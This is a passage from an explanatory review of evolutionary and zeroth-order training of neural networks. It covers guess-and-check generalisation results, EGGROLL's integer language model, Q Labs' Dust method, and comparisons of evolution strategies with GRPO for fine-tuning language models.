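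Gradient descent is known to generalise well in this problem, so the first result proves that guess and check is worse in some cases. It applies to units whose response is anti-symmetric, meaning that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. The networks in the image experiments used ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The depth result applies only to linear units. Neither proof shows what happens in an ordinary image network, and the depth finding is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's.

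### Larger training sets

Guess and check becomes impossible with more than a few dozen training examples, so researchers now use physicists' methods for counting rare states. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that, in simple networks, the most common kind of weight setting had much higher test accuracy than a typically trained network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). They simulated the weights as moving particles to estimate how many settings had each combination of training loss and test performance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that, in many of these models, the most common settings with low training loss did as well as or better than highly optimised SGD, although in one case the advantage disappeared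 when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the favourable results came from large training sets and the unfavourable ones from very small sets, so they tested sizes in between. They used networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. The images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

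They used an algorithm called Wang-Landau instead of drawing random networks until one fitted. It takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and estimates as it goes how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to reject moves into combinations whose estimated counts are already high. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are accurate. Among the settings that fit every training image, the count peaks very sharply at one test accuracy, so a setting picked at random from them would almost certainly have about that accuracy. The runs for 300 and 600 images took between 11 and 27 days each.

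The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the random fit first and SGD second.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
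| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

SGD led by 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 examples, but by only 7 to 12 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Their conclusion would reconcile the earlier studies.

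The trend is less clear than this suggests. Nearly all the shrinking happened between 30 and 300 examples, and from 300 to 600 the lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods approach 100%. Pakman and colleagues also tested gradient descent on the full training set. On MNIST with the base network, it reached 58.7% accuracy with 30 examples and 88.5% with 600, so random fits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, however, this ratio fell. The experiment suggests that random fits improve a lot with data, but it doesn't show that they catch up, and 600 examples is only 1% of MNIST.

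### Why data make good settings dominate

A theorem in *Do Highly Over-parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?* (Martinetz and Martinetz, 2023) explains why more training data should help random search find networks that generalize. A network that gets a fraction E of all possible examples wrong has a (1 − E)^n chance of fitting n random ones. Each new example therefore rules out a larger share of the bad networks than of the good ones.

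Suppose that all settings have an error of either 5% or 40%, and that the bad ones outnumber the good ones by 10,000 to 1. With 20 training examples, 36% of the good settings fit every example but only 0.004% of the bad ones do, so the two are about equally common among the fits. With 40 examples, there are nearly 10,000 good fits for every bad one. This calculation depends on how rare the good settings were to begin with, not on the number of weights.

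Good settings could initially be as rare as 1 in 10^100, in which case it would take about 500 examples for them to draw level. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) addresses this rarity by assuming that a small network can explain the data. A large network containing the small one behaves like it as long as the spare units don't disturb the units in use. This restricts only the weights leading into the units in use, and the weights among the spare units can take almost any values. In a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, a small network 10 units wide would restrict about 100,000 of the 10 million weights. A single small solution therefore corresponds to a huge volume of weight settings in the large network.

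From this, Madhow and Wang prove that random fits generalise, with an error of at most about wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large. They extend the result to training data with some wrong labels. Their work is probably the best theoretical support so far for the volume hypothesis in ReLU networks with continuous weights, but it does not support guess and check as a practical method, which they say "cannot be feasibly implemented".

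### The cost of guessing

If a random setting fits the data with probability p, guess and check needs 1/p guesses on average. We always make a first guess, and with probability 1 − p it fails and we still need the same average number of guesses, N. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

With two classes, random guessing labels all n examples correctly with probability 1/2^n. That is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. The probability for real networks can be higher because they tend to produce simple patterns, or lower because random networks often put every image in the same class. But p, the probability that a random setting fits every example, can only fall as examples are added, since each new example can only remove settings from those that fit.

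Pakman and colleagues' accuracies give a rough estimate of how fast p falls. If the settings that fit so far have a test accuracy of 75%, about 75% of them will get the next example right, so p drops to 75% of its previous value. In the base network on MNIST, random settings that fit 300 examples reach 66.6% test accuracy, and those that fit 600 reach 75.0%. If accuracy rises steadily in between, the additional 300 examples multiply p by at most 0.75^300, or about 3 × 10^−38. Doing the same for the first 300 shows that fitting all 600 would take more than 10^100 guesses. A computer making a trillion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^30.

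Even so, many solutions exist. The base network has 2^75,958 possible settings, or about 10^22,866. If 1 in 10^100 fits all 600 images, more than 10^22,000 settings do, and nearly all of them classify about 75% of new images correctly. Guess and check still can't find one, because they are such a small fraction of all possible settings.

Pakman and colleagues also explain why a random fit can generalise well even when finding it would take far too many guesses to be practical. In the standard theory, the number of examples needed for a random fit to generalise grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is now the chance of guessing the target function itself, while the number of guesses grows with 1/p. With 60,000 examples, p could be as small as 10^−1,300 and the theory would still guarantee an error of at most about 5%.

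Searches that improve a network step by step avoid this problem, as in the bit-string game. Chiang and colleagues tested two of them on 100 to 1,000 images from ten classes. *Pattern search* changes one weight at a time, and *random greedy search* tries random changes near the best setting so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. These results are better evidence for the prospects of evolutionary search than the guess-and-check results are. They don't test the volume hypothesis directly, because neither method samples evenly from the weight settings that fit the training data.

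### Many directions that help

Overparameterisation might also reduce the population that a step-by-step search needs. Kucharavy and colleagues make this argument for searches that score random perturbations separately and keep the best:

1. SGD gets very different directions from different small batches of examples. With batches of four MNIST images, the most common angle between two of them was about 80 degrees.
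2. SGD converges anyway, so all these directions must be acceptable updates.
3. A random perturbation therefore only has to land close to one of them. MNIST contains about 15,000 separate batches of four, which could divide the required population by up to 15,000.

They concluded that 10 to 100 perturbations per step should be enough for a network with about 10,000 weights. In a test with 9,854 weights and 20 perturbations per step, accuracy on MNIST passed 60% after 800 steps, or 16,000 perturbations in total. Using more perturbations per step helped only moderately.

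The test succeeded, but the third step of the argument can't explain why. With 9,854 weights, a random direction has about a 1 in 10^1,485 chance of lying within 45 degrees of a given gradient. Having 15,000 targets raises that chance to about 1 in 10^1,481.

A perturbation can help without being close to any gradient, because half of all very small steps on a smooth slope go downhill, however many weights there are. Consistent with this, Kucharavy and colleagues found that about half of random directions helped at the start of training. But each direction helps only a little. The best of 20 random directions in this network has a cosine of about 0.019 with the gradient, so a very short step along it achieves about 2% of what the same step along the gradient would. Raising the population from 20 to 2,000 less than doubles that, which is largely why small populations look adequate in such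 a search.

Kucharavy and colleagues also argue that combining perturbations is counterproductive, because the helpful ones are nearly perpendicular to each other. But helpful perturbations should be nearly perpendicular when each one contains a tiny downhill part and a large random part. Averaging such perturbations still works better than keeping the best one, as in the earlier example with a billion weights.

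A better version of the argument relies on flat directions, in which changing the weights doesn't affect the score. In 1930, Ronald Fisher showed how the size of a random change affects its chance of helping an organism, and his model applies equally well to weights. With 10,000 equally important weights, a random change 1% as long as the distance to the optimum helps 31% of the time, while a 5% change helps only 0.6% of the time. If only 200 directions affect the score, the 5% change helps 48% of the time, and the search can take steps 50 times as long with the same rate of success. A low effective rank gives an evolution strategy the same benefit, which depends on the number of directions that matter. That number may stay small as a network grows.

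Kucharavy and colleagues' measurements don't show how many directions mattered in their network, since half of all sufficiently small steps help whether few or many do. At the optimum, every random change they tried made the network worse. When they gave the trained network new classes to learn, some changes helped again, which is one reason to measure separately how often random changes improve a pretrained model.

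## How well do networks trained by evolution from scratch perform?

Starting from random weights, evolutionary search has trained networks to play video games about as well as networks trained with the gradient-based methods of 2017. The language models it has trained are much weaker. They have matched models trained by gradient descent only in comparisons that used a poor version of gradient descent, and even then they needed far more computation.

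### Games and simulated walking

Salimans and colleagues tested their evolution strategy on 51 Atari games, in which a network takes the screen image as input and chooses the joystick movements. They compared it with A3C, which was then one of the best gradient-based methods for games. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processor cores, compared with about a day for A3C.

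However, the ES needed more data than A3C, usually 3 to 10 times as much to reach the same scores. It trained on a billion frames per game, while A3C used 320 million. The extra data was manageable because each frame took only about a third as much computation. The ES had no backward pass and didn't need the part of A3C that predicts future scores.

The short training time came from running on many machines at once. Teaching a simulated human figure to walk took 11 hours on 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. That is about 200 core-hours on the small system and 240 on the large one, so the total computation didn't fall.

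Games also suit evolution unusually well. Nobody can differentiate an Atari score with respect to the joystick movements, so A3C, like evolution, has to try random actions and see which ones lead to higher scores. Backpropagation then calculates how to make those actions more likely, but the resulting gradient is a noisy estimate based on the scores. In language model pretraining, by contrast, the text contains the right next word at every position, so backpropagation can compute the exact derivative of the error, and evolution is at a much bigger disadvantage.

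Later in 2017, Felipe Petroski Such, Clune, Stanley and colleagues at Uber evolved game-playing networks with more than four million weights. Their genetic algorithm kept the best 20 of 1,000 networks and filled the next generation with copies of them, adding Gaussian noise to the weights without recombining networks. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, the ES and DQN (an older gradient-based method) each got the best score on three, and A3C did on four.

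Random search, which draws new networks and never builds on earlier ones, beat DQN on a few of the games. Crude but effective strategies for some Atari games are probably common among random networks, which makes those games a weak test of selection. On the harder task of walking, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the ES and performed slightly worse.

Gradient-based methods have since become much better than evolution at Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. A year later, EfficientZero reached roughly human scores on a set of 26 games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. The ES used a billion frames, which is about half a year of play at 60 frames per second.

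Evolution strategies remain a reasonable choice for small control networks. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with the 2017 method on 16 control and game tasks, using three-layer networks with 256 units per layer. EGGROLL did better on seven tasks, about equally well on seven and worse on two, and it often took much less time.

Outside games, early results were weaker. In 2017, Zhang, Clune and Stanley reached 99% accuracy on MNIST with an evolution strategy, which they described as the highest published figure for any evolutionary method. Networks trained by backpropagation had reached that accuracy in the 1990s.

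### EGGROLL's language model

In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a language model called EGG, which they designed for the purpose. EGG is recurrent, meaning it reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward from each character to the next. It has six layers, each 256 units wide, and does all its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. It has no activation functions, the fixed curves that ordinary units apply to their sums. Its only nonlinearity comes from clipping, which replaces a result too large for an 8-bit integer with the largest value that fits.

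The researchers trained EGG to predict the next character in MiniPile, a small, varied collection of text. Each update used 16 text sequences. The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, and the upper figure is about 700 times the largest population that Salimans and colleagues had used. Even the largest run fitted on one GPU.

The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes gives 8. The best EGG model scored 3.40. Sarkar and colleagues used backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent to train a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It scored 3.58 with the same number of layers, width and number of sequences per update as the EGG model.

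Plain SGD is a weak baseline here. Transformers are hard to train with it, and developers almost always use Adam or a similar optimiser, which gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. Small batches also put gradient descent at a disadvantage, since it could have used a larger batch with very little extra computation. The two networks also had different designs, so the gap of 0.18 bits doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

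The largest EGG run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Each variant read 100 characters between updates, so roughly a million variants processed about 105 million characters to learn from 16 sequences, or 1,600 characters of text. The difference in arithmetic was probably greater than 180-fold, because processing only 16 sequences leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas a million variants use it fully.

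Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to get more out of limited data by adding computation, which could be valuable if data ran out before computation did. But establishing this would require comparing EGG with a well-tuned gradient method that used the same computation to make many passes over the same data.

Both models also predict text poorly. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated that encoding the next letter of an English text takes about 3.3 bits if only the previous letter is known. MiniPile is harder because it includes capitals, punctuation and computer code, but a score of 3.40 still suggests that EGG had learned little beyond which characters tend to follow each other. In 2011, Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train a recurrent network with about five million weights that reached about 1.6 bits per character on Wikipedia. GPT-2 small,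 an ordinary Transformer from 2019 with 124 million weights, scores about 1.2 bits per byte on the Pile, the collection from which MiniPile comes.

The experiment is the first to show that evolution can stably pretrain a small language model with this kind of network. It doesn't show that evolution is competitive with normal training.

### Other attempts at pretraining

A month before EGGROLL, *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported pretraining a much larger model, with about a billion weights, using an ES with a population of only 30. By the formula for mirrored perturbations in the section on cost, 30 perturbations give a gradient estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient is about 3 in 100 million.

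The loss curve from Liu and colleagues does fall, but this is weak evidence. A language model with random weights can lower its loss a good deal by learning which tokens are common, which requires changing the weights in very few directions. The training set was at most 10,000 lines from novels, and the run used 1,000 updates with 5,000 samples for each variant, for a total of 150 million evaluations, or about 15,000 per line. The experiment compared several versions of ES with each other but not with gradient descent, so it can't show how much worse the model performed than it would have with backpropagation.

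Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré ran a more careful test, including an independent reproduction of EGGROLL, in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026). They trained recurrent networks with about 8.4 million weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave each method about 150 GPU-hours. One of the methods was SPSA, which James Spall published in 1992. It is essentially a simple ES with mirrored perturbations, except that it moves every weight up or down by the same amount.

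Their own method, SOMA, splits the text into clusters by topic and trains a separate small network, or expert, on each, so perturbing one expert can't affect the others' scores. The table gives their results, converted to bits per byte. The second column shows how the same models did on Wikipedia articles.

| Method | FineWeb-Edu | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| SOMA with two experts | 2.54 | 2.99 |
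| SPSA, one network | 2.89 to 3.04 | 3.25 to 3.40 |
| EGGROLL | 3.19 | 3.59 |

EGGROLL came last, behind a method more than 30 years old. The comparison used only one small model and one budget, and EGGROLL's main strength is running huge populations quickly, so it might have done better in a different set-up. Still, the result is a reason not to treat EGGROLL as a strong baseline for later methods.

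Using more perturbations per update didn't help SPSA either. Its loss was 2.89 bits per byte with 64 perturbations, 3.04 with 256 and 2.89 with 1,024. More perturbations gave better gradient estimates but left time for fewer updates, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Splitting the model worked because it reduced the variance of the gradient estimate, as predicted. With four experts, the variance should fall by a factor of 4.00, and Chaubard and colleagues measured 4.02. However, adding more experts soon brought little further improvement. Eight experts reached 2.47 bits per byte with 700 GPU-hours, while 256 experts of the same total size needed about 60 times as much computation to reach 2.42. SOMA also doesn't rely entirely on evolutionary search, since it computes exact derivatives for its output layer when it trains the initial network.

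### How Dust works

The strongest claims for pretraining without backpropagation come from Q Labs, a research company that released a method called Dust in October 2026. Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, describe it as the first zeroth-order method that can compete with backpropagation at pretraining Transformers. It is a form of node perturbation, which adds noise to the outputs of units instead of to the weights. These outputs are called activations. technews (2026), in *逆伝播なしでTransformerを学習する「Dust」は何を変えるのか*, a Japanese blog post, gives more detail on the steps:

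1. The network reads a batch of text, and Dust adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of a layer. It draws different noise for each token.
2. Dust measures how much the noise changed the network's error in predicting what follows each token. A fall in the error earns a positive reward.
3. It multiplies the noise at each token by that token's reward. Averaged over enough noise, this gives an estimate of how the error changes with each of the layer's outputs.
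4. It multiplies that estimate by the layer's inputs, which turns it into a gradient for the weights, and passes this to an ordinary optimiser such as SGD or Adam.

Dahal and colleagues call the tokens a "virtual population". In a normal ES, each variant is a whole network and gets one score per text. In Dust, a text of 4,000 tokens gives 4,000 scores in one pass. In a layer of 1,000 units, each score has to provide information about only 1,000 random numbers rather than the layer's million weights. A larger population takes more passes with fresh noise, and therefore more computation.

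The separate scores make node perturbation practical for language models. With only one score for a long text, it would lose its advantage over weight perturbation (see the section on cost). *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites work by Züge and colleagues, who found that weight perturbation can match or outperform node perturbation, depending on the length of each trial and the task's effective dimension.

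Dust's scoring is incomplete because a token's own error doesn't include the effect of its activations on predictions at later tokens. That effect passes through *attention*, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Dust therefore uses a different rule for the attention layers. According to technews, this rule gets its reward from the estimated error at the attention output. Dust also uses an ordinary ES for a few numbers that control how the layers' outputs are mixed.

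### How good is Dust?

Dahal and colleagues report that Dust comes close to backpropagation with large populations and outperforms it in several settings. Its gradient estimates aligned more closely with the true gradient as the population grew, and stayed well aligned in training runs of up to a billion tokens.

A method that estimates the gradient shouldn't normally beat the gradient itself. The most likely reason Dust sometimes did is again that plain SGD works poorly on Transformers. Noise or rescaled rewards might correct some of the faults in SGD that Adam also corrects, such as using one step size for all weights. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public competition to improve on Dust, provides some support for this. It uses a Transformer with 37.7 million weights and 10 million tokens of web text, the equivalent of fewer than a hundred novels. With SGD, Dust matches backpropagation, but with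 AdamW, a common variant of Adam, it reaches a loss of 4.167, compared with 3.769 for backpropagation with Adam. These losses mean that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 65 and 43 equally likely tokens, respectively.

Dust also used much more computation to get this worse result. Its run took 1.76 hours. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training this model by backpropagation would take about 2.3 × 10^15 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about six seconds. If Dust ran on one such chip at similar efficiency, it used about a thousand times as much computation.

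Dust looks far better than earlier zeroth-order methods. Dahal and colleagues estimate that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than EGGROLL with at least a million tokens of training data. They got this figure by extrapolating the methods' computation needs beyond the range they had tested, and it depends on their own adaptation of EGGROLL to Transformers. Still, the size of the advantage is plausible, since perturbing a layer's 1,000 outputs instead of its million weights should by itself reduce the number of perturbations about a thousandfold.

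Their most surprising result is that, with the same population, a model with 243 million weights usually reached a lower loss than one with about two million. The larger model needed about 120 times as much arithmetic per pass, so this doesn't mean that Dust can train large models with little compute. Larger models also tend to reach a lower loss with backpropagation. But if the difficulty of the search grew in proportion to the number of units, the larger model's gradient estimates should have been much worse, which could easily have cancelled out its advantage. The result therefore fits the idea that only a modest number of directions matter, and it extends the evidence for this from models already trained by gradient descent to models trained from scratch.

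Outsiders have been able to run and change the code, and in the competition's first ten days they cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, partly by spreading the work over several GPUs. The best final loss fell from 4.167 to 3.676, which is better than backpropagation with Adam. Q Labs acknowledges that backpropagation is still ahead when it uses the same improved optimiser, and that most of the record-breaking entries were tuned to this one small setting. One of the most helpful changes was to measure how a token's activations affect the predictions at later tokens, an effect that Dust's main rule leaves out.

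The technews post is enthusiastic about the idea but warns against concluding that Dust has overtaken backpropagation. It says that Dahal and colleagues don't offer Dust as an efficient replacement today. They argue that as computation gets cheaper, a general search that wastes a lot of it may eventually beat a more efficient method that restricts which networks people can build. They compare this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from games against itself and overtook a version that had started from human games. But AlphaGo Zero was trained by backpropagation, and it surpassed its predecessor by a wide margin, a result Dust has not yet matched.

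### Does Dust still count as evolution?

On a broad definition, Dust is related to evolution strategies. It generates random variations, scores them, and gives more weight to those that score well, without computing derivatives through the network. *An Educated Guess* (2026) groups node perturbation with evolution strategies and weight perturbation as zeroth-order methods, and describes a family of methods that ranges from perturbing weights to something like perturbing units.

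Unlike natural selection, Dust tests variations that cannot be inherited. A genetic algorithm scores whole networks and can copy their weights into the next generation. ES is less like biology because it blends all the variants into one update, but each variant is still a complete set of weights that could be kept. Dust adds noise to a token's activations, and that noise exists only while the network is processing the token. To convert the noise into a change of weights, Dust needs a rule from calculus and access to the inside of the network, like any form of node perturbation.

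The best entries in the competition resembled evolution even less. A contributor called spicylemonade replaced the random noise with a *Hadamard cycle*, a fixed set of mutually perpendicular patterns of +1 and −1. The smallest useful example is the pair of directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were enough to find the gradient of the toy network with two weights. For a layer with 1,024 units, 1,024 such patterns measure the derivative for every unit, with no error from random sampling. Q Labs describes this as working "without a population" and credits it with the biggest jump in both of the competition's rankings.

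This method has no random variation or selection. It measures slopes systematically, like flipping each bit in turn in the guessing game. Training without a backward pass has now beaten a standard form of backpropagation in one small setting, but it did so by measuring the gradient more precisely, so it would be misleading to count this as a success for evolution.

### Networks without usable derivatives

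Evolution has a clearer advantage when a network's operations prevent ordinary backpropagation. Suppose a network rounds 2.3 to 2. Raising the 2.3 slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero, and backpropagation gives every earlier weight a gradient of zero. At 2.5 the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. An evolution strategy can still learn, because some of its variants differ enough to land on the other side of the jump and get a different score.

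This problem affects several kinds of network:

- Integer networks such as EGG round or clip their results at every step.
- Spiking networks imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up its input over time and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold, so its output jumps from nothing to a full pulse.
- Some networks contain a search or a piece of ordinary software. Liu and colleagues give the example of a language model that looks up relevant earlier text with a fast approximate search, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest attaching modules for memory or calculation.
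- Analog chips have derivatives in principle, but small differences between chips mean that nobody knows them exactly. This is why Oripov and colleagues study training by perturbation.

Evolution can use features of computer arithmetic that backpropagation does not account for. In 2017, Jakob Foerster, then at OpenAI, built a network for MNIST with no activation functions. In exact arithmetic, such a network can compute only linear functions, and backpropagation trained it to about 92% test accuracy. But computers round extremely small numbers to zero, which makes the network slightly nonlinear. An ES exploited this rounding and reached about 97%.

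The main measured result for a language model comes from EGG, a pure integer network. Evolution trained it directly, which ordinary backpropagation couldn't have done.

However, engineers often get around the problem without evolution. To train an integer network, they can keep a high-precision copy of the weights, round it for the forward pass, and ignore the rounding when they calculate the gradient, a method called a *straight-through estimator*. For spiking networks, they replace the jump with a smooth curve during the backward pass only. The resulting gradients are strictly wrong, but they work well. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used a straight-through estimator to train BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with two billion weights that can each be only −1, 0 or 1, on four trillion tokens. It performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size and was hundreds of times larger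 than EGG.

Evolution is therefore most useful where such approximations fail, or where nobody knows the system's internal workings well enough to make one. For integer language models, the most informative test would be to train EGG itself with a straight-through estimator and the same amount of computation. Given how well BitNet works, the approximate gradient would probably perform better than evolution.

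## Can evolution improve a large model that gradients have already trained?

Evolution strategies do much better in post-training, where they start from a language model pretrained with gradient descent. With only about 30 variants per update, they have improved models with billions of weights roughly as much as reinforcement learning does. Researchers still disagree about why so few variants are enough and whether the improved models lose other skills.

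### Why post-training suits evolution

Backpropagation gets exact derivatives in pretraining, but not in post-training for reasoning. There, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, perhaps a thousand tokens long, and a program checks the final answer and scores the whole solution 1 or 0. As with Atari games, reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradient from the scores of samples, so its estimates are noisy, like those of ES.

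The usual method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem and rates each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. Backpropagation then raises the probability of every token in above-average answers and lowers it for every token in below-average ones, with a limit on the size of the change.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same rating, so the rating doesn't show which tokens caused a mistake. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that ES involves less noise. Reinforcement learning picks each token at random, so the score of a thousand-token answer depends on a thousand random choices. ES randomly perturbs the weights once to create each variant, which then always picks the most likely next token. Any difference between two variants' scores on the same problems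 therefore comes from their weights.

### Scores against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of billion-weight language models with a standard ES. They used a population of 30 variants, whereas earlier researchers had often used thousands for much smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the GRPO column shows the better result from two group sizes. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

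| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned those methods separately for each model and used the same ES settings throughout. The smallest model illustrates one way GRPO can fail. If a model solves 0.1% of problems, a group of 30 answers contains a correct one only 3% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same score.

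ES was also more consistent between runs. In a second task, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers and ran each method four times. They report that the reward varied 15.5 times as much with GRPO as with ES, but that figure compares the least consistent GRPO setting with the most consistent ES setting. For the two settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about 5. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, but those trained with ES never did.

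Later work suggests that the GRPO results in the table were too low. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4%, nearly four times the earlier figure, and ES reached 53.0%. With Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored 15.2%, close to the earlier result, but GRPO scored 37.6%, up from 14.5% in the earlier work. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points.

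*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the opposite with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. After 300 updates, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate, and which one scores higher seems to depend on the model, the task and the tuning.

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, their faster form of ES, with GRPO on Countdown, using a version of RWKV-7 with 1.5 billion weights. With the same hardware and running time, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel and made 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 and made 915. If each update used one parallel batch, EGGROLL evaluated about 630,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, so one GPU can run many copies at once. EGGROLL's advantage may be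 smaller on an ordinary Transformer, which needs more memory for longer texts and so leaves less room for parallel copies.

### Solving a problem at least once

Accuracy on a single try doesn't show one difference between the two methods. *Pass@K* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K tries. Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both 50%. Another model solves each problem 40% of the time, so its Pass@1 is 40%, but its Pass@32 is almost 100%. The second model is more useful when a program can check the answers.

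GRPO tends to produce the first kind of model. It reinforces the correct answers it samples, which are usually those the model already favours, so rarer correct answers become rarer still. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning usually did better with one try, but ES overtook it after about two. Given enough tries, the original Qwen2.5 models also overtook the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by ES.

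Hayes and colleagues also counted how many problems on three tests a 7-billion-weight mathematics model began solving after training, and how many it stopped solving. With ES, the model gained 84 problems and lost 24, while with reinforcement learning it gained 52 and lost 106. However, several of these researchers had also developed the ES method, and they used a reinforcement learning model that another group had trained and published. Other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

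In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a separate group, gave both methods the same amount of computation. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks, then trained a fourth on harder problems and gave it four mathematics tests. The table shows average Pass@1 and Pass@32 in percent.

| Model | Before | GRPO | ES |
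|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO had the best Pass@1 and ES the best Pass@32 for all four models. But ES raised Pass@32 by less than two points in each case, and it slightly lowered the largest model's Pass@1. ES seems mainly to preserve the range of problems a model could already solve, while GRPO often narrows that range as it improves first-try accuracy.

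Ba and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If one variant solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, at least one succeeds 91% of the time when each tries once, whereas a single model with a 50% success rate succeeds at least once in two tries only 75% of the time. Diversity among the variants therefore helps the population. But an ES produces one final set of weights, and the proof that it keeps this benefit relies on a very strong assumption, so the experiments are better evidence for the effect. To carry over a one-point advantage in Pass@32, the final model's success rate must be within about 0.03 percentage points, on average, of the rate for a mixture of the variants weighted towards the better ones.

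### Does evolution damage other skills?

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. ES stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the drop to ES moving the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

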